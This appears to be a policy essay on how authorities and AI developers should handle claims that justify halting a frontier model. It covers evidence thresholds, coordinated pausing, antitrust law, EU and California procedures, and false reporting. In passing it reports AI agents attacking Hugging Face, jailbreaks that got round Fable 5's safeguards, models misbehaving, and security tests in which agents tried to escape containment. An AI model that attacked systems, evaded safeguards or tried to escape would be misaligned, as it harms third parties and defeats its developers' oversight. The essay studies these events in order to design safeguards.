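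Suppose investigators use the three days to run a check that passes 90% of genuine claims and only 5% of false ones. A claim that passes has a 58% chance of being genuine, well above the 14% needed to justify continuing the halt for the other 57 days. A claim that fails has a less than 1% chance of being genuine, and the halt should end.

A short halt does little harm only if the authority can undo it. By Silva's account, the embargo led to the destruction of about six million crates of Chilean fruit in the United States and Canada, and that fruit was lost whatever investigators later found. A developer can switch a model back on after a halt, but not if the authority has made it delete the model's weights.

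An automatic end date also protects a developer from having to bargain to get a halt lifted. Anthropic had no such protection when it negotiated the return of Fable 5.

A three-day halt might still be enough for a manipulator if it fell during a product launch or gave a short seller time to profit. Someone could also make a new claim every week. A second halt should therefore require new evidence, not just a repeat of the same threat. The FDA in effect applied this principle when it reopened the market despite the third call.

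### More proof for longer halts

The threshold rises as a halt continues. Competitors get further ahead and customers leave for good, which increases W, while repairs by the developer reduce M. Investigators have also had more time to gather evidence, so a lack of evidence counts for more. The stages could be arranged as follows, with lengths that are only illustrative.

| Length of halt | Evidence | Rights of the developer |
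|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | One credible claim with details that others can check | To see the evidence at once |
| Up to 60 days | Confirmation from a second, independent source | A hearing before the first 3 days end |
| Longer | Proof that the danger is more likely real than not | A full hearing, written reasons and an appeal |

The second source must be able to contradict the first, as a victim's logs can contradict a developer's report. A manipulator who wanted a long halt would then have to corrupt two sets of records held by people with different interests, which is much harder than making a telephone call. The requirement would be unfair to a claimant whose only possible second source is the accused developer, so it should not protect a developer that refuses to open its records.

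A hearing lets the accused point out facts that officials may not know. Chilean officials and exporters met the FDA after the first call, and the agency then concluded that the call was a hoax. But after the grape test, it consulted them mainly about how to inspect the fruit. A hearing does little good if the accused hasn't seen the evidence, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the order to withdraw Fable 5.

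A halt can come before the hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let a city seize poultry that inspectors considered rotten without first hearing the owner, partly because the owner could sue afterwards and recover its value if the inspectors were wrong. The Chilean growers had no such remedy. US drug law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, provided the manufacturer gets a prompt hearing. A developer could likewise get a hearing by the second day of a provisional halt.

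### When a danger moves faster than the proof

The main objection to all these safeguards is that an AI system can do its damage before anyone has finished checking. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI recognised its own part in it. An authority that insisted on a second source might get one only after the harm was done.

A low threshold already allows action without proof. In the example above, a 2% chance of a real danger was enough for a three-day halt. The people running a system can stop even sooner, because they know it best and pausing their own test is a minor disruption. The UK institute did this in July, ending its runs before it knew what the agents had done. OpenAI instead resumed its cybersecurity tests that month despite an early warning, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI could have acted faster at that point without an outside authority or a contested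 claim.

The objection is more serious when M is very large. If missing a danger would do 9,999 times as much harm as a needless halt, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and almost any anonymous call would be enough to justify a halt. The FDA investigated about 3,800 tampering threats and incidents between 1984 and 1989, roughly two a day, and could not have stopped food sales for each of them. A claimant can easily allege a larger catastrophe, and if liars choose the largest ones, those claims are the least likely to be true. The authority should therefore estimate M from independent tests of what the model can do, and give no weight to how frightening the claim sounds.

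When those tests show that a model could cause irreversible harm within hours, the authority should halt it on weak evidence and accept that a liar will occasionally succeed. It can limit the cost of false alarms by shortening the investigation. If a halt costs a developer $10 million a day, records that let investigators check a claim in one day instead of three would save the developer $20 million on every false alarm.

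## What a halt covers and how long it lasts

A false alarm that costs one developer $10 million a day would cost $80 million a day if it stopped eight developers of the same size. The scope of a halt also affects who has a reason to lie.

A halt can apply to deployment, training or both. The order against Fable 5 did not cover training, so it mainly cost Anthropic sales. If training stops too, the developer falls behind on its next model, which matters more to a rival state or a company in a close race.

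The table rates what each claimant would gain, leaving out the cost of the deception and the risk of exposure. The ratings are judgments, and they assume that the rival company sells a comparable model, the rival state's own developers are outside the rule, the activist wants a general halt, and the insider has a grievance against the employer and owns no shares. "Everyone" means every frontier developer the rule covers.

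| What stops | Rival company | Rival state | Activist | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, deployment only | Small gain | Almost none | Almost none | Some gain |
| One model, training too | Some gain | Small gain | Small gain | Some gain |
| One developer, deployment only | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |
| One developer, training too | Largest gain | Some gain | Some gain | Largest gain |
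| Similar models at all developers, deployment only | Little gain, or a loss | Some gain | Some gain | Large gain |
| Similar models at all developers, training too | Little gain, or a loss | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Everyone, deployment only | Loss | Some gain | Some gain | Some gain |
| Everyone, training too | Loss | Largest gain | Largest gain | Some gain |

An insider with a grievance against their employer gains nothing extra from a wider halt, and may gain less, because the employer loses less ground if its competitors stop too. An insider who shares the activist's aims counts as an activist here.

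### Making the claimant stop too

In the first payoff example, a company had a 5% chance of causing a halt worth $2 billion to it, so its expected gain was $100 million, against an expected cost of $65 million. If the rule stops every developer with a similar model, and the claimant loses $1.5 billion from its own halt, the net gain from a halt shrinks to $500 million and the expected gain falls to $25 million, which is less than the expected cost. In this example, the deception stops paying once the claimant's own loss exceeds $700 million. Even the $25 million is an overestimate, because customers can't switch to a company that has also stopped, so the $2 billion would shrink too.

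This remedy works less well on a company with little to lose. A laggard with few sales that would lose only $200 million would still have an expected gain of $90 million from the claim. A shared halt that stopped only training would instead work less well on the company with the best model, which could keep selling it while the rule prevented everyone else from building a better one.

A shared halt appeals to activists. The activist in the earlier example expected to gain $100,000 from a false claim that might stop the whole industry, at an expected cost of $40,000. If she valued a halt of one developer at only 27% as much, in line with the estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, she would expect to gain $27,000, and the claim would no longer be worth making.

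The same applies to a state outside the agreement. With the earlier figures for a faked incident (a 3% chance of success and a $5 billion gain from stopping one project), a penalty above about $480 million makes the fake unprofitable. If the halt stops every rival project and is worth $20 billion, the penalty has to exceed about $2 billion.

A rule that halts everyone deters companies from using a false claim to stop a competitor, because they would have to stop too. It also lets a single false claim halt the whole industry. This tradeoff is reasonable if competitors are the main danger and claims are hard to fake, but bad if anyone can make a claim anonymously.

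### The coordinated pausing scheme

The most detailed plan for a shared halt comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same with similar models and holds back related research.
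3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the failed model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

A failed test triggers the halt, so someone who invents a break-in by a rival's agent cannot trigger it directly. A manipulator would have to corrupt the test, the tester or the developer's own staff. The scheme is also meant for rare cases, and Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold for danger. But they don't define that threshold or say how to decide which models count as similar.

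The definition of similarity could matter more than the test. Anthropic played down the Fable 5 jailbreak by showing that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Under a rule that also halts similar models, somebody could have used that result to argue for halting OpenAI and the maker of Kimi too.

Sharing every pause also exposes each developer to more false alarms. Suppose eight developers each test four safe models a year, and each model has a 2% chance of failing by mistake. If a developer stopped only for its own failures, it would have about an 8% chance of at least one needless pause a year. If every failure stopped all eight, the chance would be about 48%. Sharing pauses would also make deliberate false triggers more likely, because a manipulator could stop all eight by targeting the developer with the weakest controls.

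Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might trigger pauses dishonestly to delay its competitors, and that trailing developers might do it to catch up, particularly if different auditors test different companies. They propose guarding against the leader with transparent tests, which other researchers can check, and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that rigging a test would take several teams, and that the teams would trust one another less if any member could safely report the plan.

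Those measures suit a fraud that a company's leadership organises. They would do much less against one employee who controls the test, or a foreign agent who has gained access to it. Transparency also conflicts with another of their recommendations, that testers keep some of their methods secret so developers cannot train models to pass. An independent auditor with full access could check a secret test, but then everyone has to trust the auditor.

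Critics have doubted that one auditor would serve the whole industry. Auditing is profitable, so several firms would probably compete, and developers might prefer the most lenient. If an auditor ordered a pause, its client might also sue over lost profits. Both pressures would make false triggers rarer, but they would also lead auditors to miss real dangers.

Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the risk that a pause would let China catch up. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit the supply of chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier models. The last reason is now less convincing, given what Kimi K2.7 could do in Anthropic's retests.

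The scheme would be harder to abuse if one developer's failure did not automatically stop the others. Investigators could first run the failed test on each similar model, with the same number of attempts, and stop only the models that also failed. A failure fabricated at one company would be unlikely to recur at the others. Testing takes time, so a short precautionary halt for everyone would still make sense if irreversible harm could occur within hours.

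### Antitrust law and agreed pauses

Competitors who agree to stop work may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

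The risk differs among the four versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe. The last column gives Felstead's assessment.

| Version | Who can set off a stop at other companies | Who decides on the restart | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; published test results create public pressure | Each developer for itself | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Any member whose model fails an outside test | The developers together | High |
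| Mutual auditor | The auditor, under a separate contract with each developer | The auditor | Lower, but still present |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Largely removed |

Commitment, notification and penalties for breaking it make a pause likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they would also prove an illegal agreement. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages if they were wrong.

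Purely voluntary pausing avoids the problem but may achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks an act of Congress would be the cleanest solution, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy, but sees no sign that one is coming soon.

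Treating agreed pauses as suspect under antitrust law also has some value, because a leader that used a pause to hold back its competitors would be doing what the law is meant to prevent. Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow, with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for collusion. One condition could be that an independent party confirms the danger before any competitor has to stop, which would also address false triggers.

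Letting the developers jointly decide on the restart is the weakest part of a pausing agreement. It gives competitors a say in how long the accused company stays stopped, so a company that gained from a false trigger could prolong its gain by voting against a restart.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026 were much narrower than the scheme envisages.

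| Pause | What stopped | What went on | What allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack: two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research and products | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier run | Smaller runs, to test behaviour and safeguards | New safety and security requirements |
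| Anthropic, after the incidents it disclosed in July: several weeks | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | Other training | A new monitoring classifier, and new practices for outside testers |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape | Repairs to the flaws those tests found |

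OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the first two pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the third pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the fourth. On 28 September, OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press.

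In August, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra models, and its researchers moved much of their computing to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week the processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class work had used roughly a quarter of the computing power measured, and that the total fell by about 2%. The comparison covers one week and one kind of training, and an hour of computing on a weaker model may be worth less to the company. OpenAI also says that the wider security work was very costly and delayed frontier research.

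A competitor or regulator who wanted to slow OpenAI down would therefore have gained less from such a narrow halt than the word "pause" suggests. If a halt restricts one model, the developer will probably move its chips and staff to another, perhaps one that has been less thoroughly tested.

None of these pauses was a response to a false claim. Both companies accepted that their models had misbehaved, and they could keep the halts narrow because they knew which runs were dangerous. An outside authority with less information would probably stop more. The companies also had a commercial reason not to stop too much. While OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted this could put the two companies on different release schedules as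 both prepared to list their shares.

Pauses can also affect work that is not under suspicion. From April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before use in training. A routine inspection ended this halt, with no claimant and no dispute about blame.

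### Who has to prove that work can resume

Anthropic has written that a credible pause must "specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Alaga and Schuett tie the restart to a safety threshold, which they suggest might be higher than the threshold for stopping. A higher threshold is sensible after a genuine failure, when investigators have learned that their tests missed something, but unfair after a false one. Suppose a model must stop if it completes 10 or more of 100 dangerous tasks, and may resume only when it completes fewer than five. A model that completes seven is safe enough to keep running. If somebody rigs its test to show 12, it has to stop, and exposing the fraud would not be enough to restart it, because seven is still too many to resume.

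The burden of proof should therefore depend on what investigators have established. Until they confirm the incident, the authority should have to justify continuing the halt. Once they confirm it, the developer should have to show that it has repaired the flaw. If they find that the claim was false, the halt should end at once, without a safety test, unless the inquiry has found a different danger. A developer that must prove, from the first day of a halt, that its model is safe may never manage it, as Anthropic found when officials reportedly asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass.

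Some people think that frontier development should stop whether or not an incident occurs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours a worldwide halt until the field has good reason to be confident that work can resume safely, which could take decades. A government that accepted this argument would not need an incident to justify a halt. Starting the halt with one would be unwise, because the whole policy could be discredited if the incident were exposed as fake.

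When a halt is small enough, companies already put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If OpenAI's new monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A mistaken pause does little harm because it affects only one activity and the people checking the alarm have the records. The same rule would do far more harm if an outsider's claim could stop a whole company.

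In all four pauses, the company itself decided when it was safe to resume. OpenAI set itself a demanding test before its October restart, having teams of AI agents attack its defences and repairing the flaws they found. But it announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after resuming, so any competitors that had agreed to stop with it would not have known in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, and the two groups said they had not verified the repairs.

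An independent official would be a more credible judge of whether the developer can restart, but would have a reason to keep delaying the decision, because the public would hold the official responsible for a disaster and not for the developer's losses. A deadline would help. For example, the developer could submit evidence of its repair, and the halt would lapse unless the authority explained within ten days what was still missing.

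The halt must also allow that evidence to be gathered. Most of the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August went to testing its new safety and security measures. A ban on running the model would have prevented those tests. Exempting safety work could create a loophole, because some safety techniques also make models more capable, so Alaga and Schuett suggest limits on the computing power and data used for safety work during a pause.

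### Fixed terms and fresh claims

Automatic expiry suits halts over unconfirmed claims. It works badly after a confirmed incident, because a developer that knows the halt will end after 60 days can wait without repairing anything. A halt over a confirmed incident should end when the developer has made the repair.

Alaga and Schuett warn that during a long halt, developers may keep improving their methods while they cannot train large models, then combine the improvements once training resumes, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. A months-long halt set off by a false trigger could therefore make the restart more dangerous.

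A claimant can also try to prolong a halt by making new claims. This works best if the rule requires a quiet period before work resumes. Suppose the halt ends only after T days without a new claim, and claims arrive at random at an average rate of r a day. The average length of the halt is then

(e^(rT) − 1) / r

where e is about 2.718. With a quiet period of three days, the results are as follows.

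| New claims | Average length of the halt |
|---|---|
| None | 3 days |
| One a week | 3.7 days |
| One a day | 19 days |
| Two a day | 201 days |

In the late 1980s, the FDA received roughly two tampering reports a day. A famous AI model could attract at least as many, mostly from honest people who had read about the first claim. At that rate, a few activists could keep a model offline for most of a year without producing any good evidence.

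The rule should instead give each claim its own deadline, so a claim that arrives on the second day doesn't extend the first claim's deadline. Repeated claims could still cause a series of separate short halts. A limit, such as six days of unconfirmed halts in any 90, would stop that. But a manipulator could then work out how many false claims would use up the allowance, after which a genuine warning could not cause a provisional halt. The limit should therefore not apply when the evidence comes from records that the claimant could not have written, such as the developer's own logs.

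## Screening claims and punishing false ones without silencing true ones

A cap on unconfirmed halts limits the damage from false claims but does little to discourage them. A halt rule can also restrict who may bring a claim, require evidence at the outset and punish people who lie. Each of these measures may deter honest claimants too.

### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem, because a state could demand an inspection of a rival's site to spy on or embarrass it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 both let any member request an inspection of another member's territory. Both give an Executive Council of member states a say, but the treaties differ on what happens if the council cannot agree.

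The table compares the convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* with the test ban treaty as published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to run it.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the council | 41 states | 51 states |
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not happen |
| Votes that change this | 31 against (three quarters), within 12 hours, if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention | 30 in favour, within 96 hours |
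| Evidence in the request | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring network, or from a state's own lawful technical means |
| Penalty for abuse | Possibly some of the cost | Possibly the cost of preparations, and suspension of the right to request inspections or sit on the council |

If 55% of each council favoured an inspection and the rest opposed it, the test ban request would get 28 votes and fail. The chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because only 18 or 19 members would vote to stop it. Abstentions widen the difference because they in effect count for the inspection under the convention and against it under the test ban treaty. The convention therefore risks needless inspections, while the test ban treaty risks missing a violation.

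The test ban treaty can screen claims more strictly because it has another way to detect cheating. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) describes its monitoring system, which sends seismic, radioactivity and other data to an international centre. An informant's story is not enough to request an inspection. Chemical weapons have no comparable network, and a plant that makes them can look like an ordinary chemical factory, so the chemical weapons convention has to accept weaker evidence. AI incidents are somewhere in between, because logs could do the job of a monitoring network, but the accused developer usually holds them.

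After the council approves a test ban inspection, the inspectors report within 25 days and carry on unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. If they later recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the council object. A halt rule could work similarly, with an investigator's advice to lift a halt taking effect unless the authority gives reasons for rejecting it.

Neither procedure appears to have been used. The test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states on its list ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, the convention's name for an inspection on demand. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma in April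 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has made it easy to request an inspection of another member for nearly 30 years, and no government has made a request, abusive or genuine. The lack of abuse is only weak evidence about AI, because the procedure has gone unused and because governments have to sign their requests and face the other members afterwards. An inspection is also much less harmful than a halt. An AI regime could follow the convention for access to a developer's records, granting it unless members vote against it, and follow the nuclear test ban treaty for long halts, starting one only if members vote for it.

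### The EU route from complaint to recall

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed written procedure for going from a complaint to the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's powers over the developers of these models began on 2 August 2026. The conditions below come from the current text of the Act, including *Article 90*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, and from the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

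| Step | Who acts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A company that builds AI products on the model | Reasons to think the developer broke its duties |
| Alert | A scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level |
| Evaluation of the model | The AI Office, a part of the Commission | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request for safeguards | The Commission | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
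| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | The Commission | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Urgent interim order | The Commission | A risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement |

According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the companies that can complain, called downstream providers, must identify themselves, sign the form and explain what the developer did wrong. A complaint must concern the developer's legal duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, so describing a model's misbehavior isn't enough unless the complaint points to a breach.

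A competitor could probably qualify as a complainant by building a product on the model it wanted to attack, but it would have to do so openly. *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that the Commission keeps complaint files for 10 years and that the accused can read them when defending itself. The complainant may comment before the Commission closes the case, but the new rules don't give it a right to read the accused's file. This removes one reason to make a false claim, getting a competitor's secrets.

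An honest company that depends on the developer it would accuse may also stay silent if it has to be named. The European Commission has a tool for anonymous reports, but only for people with a professional connection to AI developers or users. Members of the public can use the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but not for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person might complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but it notes that this reading of the law is unconfirmed.

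The scientific panel is a stronger screen. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the 60 experts whom the Commission appointed in June. They must have no conflicts of interest with AI companies, and an alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A manipulator would therefore have to deceive most of the panel, although a convincing forgery might do that. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

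Oddly, the Act sets a clearer evidence requirement for requesting safeguards than for requesting a recall, since only the power to request safeguards refers to an earlier evaluation. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a developer could still challenge a recall based on weak evidence. But ignoring the request in the meantime would be risky, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

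The interim order is the easiest step to abuse because the Commission can issue it before opening formal proceedings, with only a prima facie finding (one that appears sound on first examination). The order can keep a model off the market, and the regulation sets no end date for it. A false claimant would still have to make the event look like a breach of the developer's duties.

*Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), a provision of EU product law that the AI Act applies to developers, requires the authority to state its exact grounds and normally allow at least 10 working days for a reply. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the American ultimatum over Fable 5. The EU rules protect developers better than that, except in an emergency, when a manipulator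 is most likely to act.

The new procedural rules also require an accused developer's replies to be correct and complete. They place no equivalent duty on the complainant.

### Public reports in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident", but doesn't let the office order a halt. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

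A report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Most qualifying events involve death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore not qualify.

This is a reasonable design for collecting warnings. A liar gains little from a report that cannot stop anyone and that the state keeps out of its public records system, and an honest person can file one without a lawyer or proof. Ortega also suggests that a federal incident regime may need to accept reports from users and from companies that build on a model, so that the government doesn't depend on developers alone. The federal process Jay Clayton is considering would be narrower. MeriTalk describes it as a way for companies and agencies to identify harms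 and coordinate their responses.

A report made in California could still lead to a halt elsewhere, because the office may pass reports to the federal government. Federal officials could then act on a claim under powers like those they used against Fable 5. Any report the office passes on should therefore include a clear statement of whether anyone has checked it.

### How drug companies used a safety channel against competitors

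Drug regulation provides better evidence of what happens when a competitor profits from raising a safety concern. Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to act, including by requiring more tests before it approves a drug. A company that sells a brand-name drug profits from every month that the FDA delays approving cheaper generic copies, and its scientists can usually find some question to raise.

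The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this accusation against Shire ViroPharma in February 2017. ViroPharma sold Vancocin capsules, an antibiotic for a dangerous bowel infection, and Shire had since bought the company. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2012 ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three lawsuits to delay generic versions. The main dispute was whether laboratory tests could show that a generic worked the same way or manufacturers needed trials in patients. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's arguments in April 2012 and approved generics.

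The FTC lost its case against ViroPharma without a trial on whether the submissions were a sham. It had sued under a provision that applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and ViroPharma had stopped making them about five years earlier. A federal court dismissed the case in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in February 2019. A similar provision would be useless against a false trigger, which might take only days to succeed, so any penalty has to apply to past conduct.

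Congress had already tried to limit such delay in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The law has several parts that could suit claims about AI:

- The FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition unless delay is necessary to protect public health.
- It must answer within a deadline, originally 180 days and now 150.
- It may reject a petition at once if the main purpose is delay and the petition raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.
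- Petitioners must certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have included the unfavourable information they know of, when they learned the facts, and who is paying them.

The certification would be especially useful against provoked incidents. A consultant who made 20,000 attempts to draw out one failure, then reported only the failure, would commit a crime by omitting unfavourable information. Requiring claimants to state when they learned the facts would make it harder to save a warning for the week of a rival's launch. Disclosing payment from a competitor of the accused company would give the investigator a reason to look more closely, without preventing the claim.

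Companies kept filing petitions after 2007. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found in *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016) that the FDA denied 92% of the petitions it decided under this law between 2011 and 2015. A denied petition isn't necessarily dishonest, because a company may sincerely want more testing than the FDA thinks necessary. But a competitor's safety concern should get less weight when that competitor stands to gain millions from delay.

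Ignoring competitors' warnings would still be a mistake, because a warning can be well founded even when the company giving it stands to gain. Biovail, which made the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, petitioned the FDA in 2005 for stricter tests of generic versions. The FDA rejected most of the petition in 2006 and approved generics. In 2012 it concluded that one of them, Budeprion XL 300 mg, was not equivalent to the original, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Patients' complaints did more than Biovail's petition to prompt that finding.

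### Crimes of false reporting

The United States has no federal crime written specifically for false AI incidents. Several existing laws cover parts of the problem.

| Federal law | What it punishes | Maximum prison term | Would it cover a false AI incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Tampering Act | Knowingly false claims that someone has dangerously contaminated a consumer product | 5 years | Probably not |
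| False Statements Act | Knowingly and wilfully false statements on a material point to a federal agency | 5 years | Yes, if the claimant told the agency |
| Hoax statute | False information about certain serious crimes, including attacks with biological weapons | 5 years, or more if someone is hurt | Only if the story involves such a crime |
| Securities fraud law | Deception in connection with trading shares | 20 years | Yes, for a short seller who lies to move the price |

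The Anti-Tampering Act provided grounds for the arrests in the Pepsi case. It covers food, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and household goods that people use up, but not chatbots. Congress could extend it to AI systems with a short amendment. The amendment should keep the requirements that the claimant knew the information was false and that the circumstances made people likely to believe it.

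The False Statements Act is broader because it doesn't require an oath or a written complaint, so a false account given to a cabinet secretary by telephone could be a crime. But it doesn't cover a fabricated story that the claimant gives only to the press, even if officials read it and order a halt. Someone who stages an incident by breaking into a computer can also face hacking charges. Someone who provokes real misbehaviour and describes it selectively is much harder to prosecute, because each statement may be true. The drug petitioner's certification addresses this problem by making an omission punishable.

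These laws cannot reach most foreign agents or anonymous callers who are never identified. An authority can still investigate an anonymous claim, but it should be less willing to order a halt unless it has supporting records that the claimant could not have written.

### When a claim is a sham

The accused developer may want to sue the competitor that made the claim, but US antitrust law generally protects people who petition the government, even if they hope the result will ruin a competitor. The Supreme Court based this protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, largely on the right to petition. It doesn't cover a sham, where the petitioner uses the process itself, rather than its result, to harm a competitor.

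The Court defined a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A hotel company rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms, and Columbia and other film studios sued it for copyright infringement. The studios lost, but the hotel company claimed that they had sued to stop it competing with them. The Court ruled for the studios using a test with two parts:

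1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. If it is baseless, the court asks whether the litigant was trying to harm a competitor through the process itself and not through its outcome.

Because the studios had reasonable grounds to sue, their motives did not matter. If courts applied the same test to reports of AI incidents, a competitor that invented a break-in would probably fail it. A company like Amazon would pass whatever its motive, because its researchers did get round Fable 5's safeguards. Many provoked and inflated incidents would also pass, because they contain some fact that a reasonable person might report.

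Two points of law could make the test stricter. For a long series of filings, several appeals courts instead ask whether the company filed without regard to merit, an approach that would fit someone who makes a new claim every week. The Supreme Court also left open how far the protection covers a litigant who wins by fraud. This matters for a halt because a good forgery might make a claim look reasonable to anyone who hadn't seen the original records.

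The test makes lawsuits a poor defence against opportunistic claims, but it rightly puts the truth of a claim before its motive. A rival has the skill and the incentive to look for flaws that nobody else is looking for. If its finding is accurate, users are in the same danger no matter who found the flaw.

### People who are honestly wrong

Penalties large enough to deter a company can frighten an honest individual far more. An engineer who gains nothing from a halt may believe there is a 1% chance that she will be wrongly found to have lied in an inquiry. With a $1 million fine, her expected loss from reporting would be $10,000, and a cautious person with a mortgage might stay silent even if the fine were much smaller. The authority should therefore scale fines to the claimant's likely gain.

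Employees also have reason to fear losing their jobs or shares if they speak up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees who reported fraud and were publicly named, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. That figure may overstate the usual risk because it leaves out people who reported quietly and suffered no harm, but future whistleblowers will have heard mainly about the public cases. OpenAI once threatened in its exit agreements to take vested shares from departing staff who criticised the company. It dropped the threat in May 2024 after the news site Vox reported it, and said it had never carried it out.

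Whistleblower laws generally protect people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were mistaken. SB 53 applies this standard to employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects anyone who learned of a matter through work and had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

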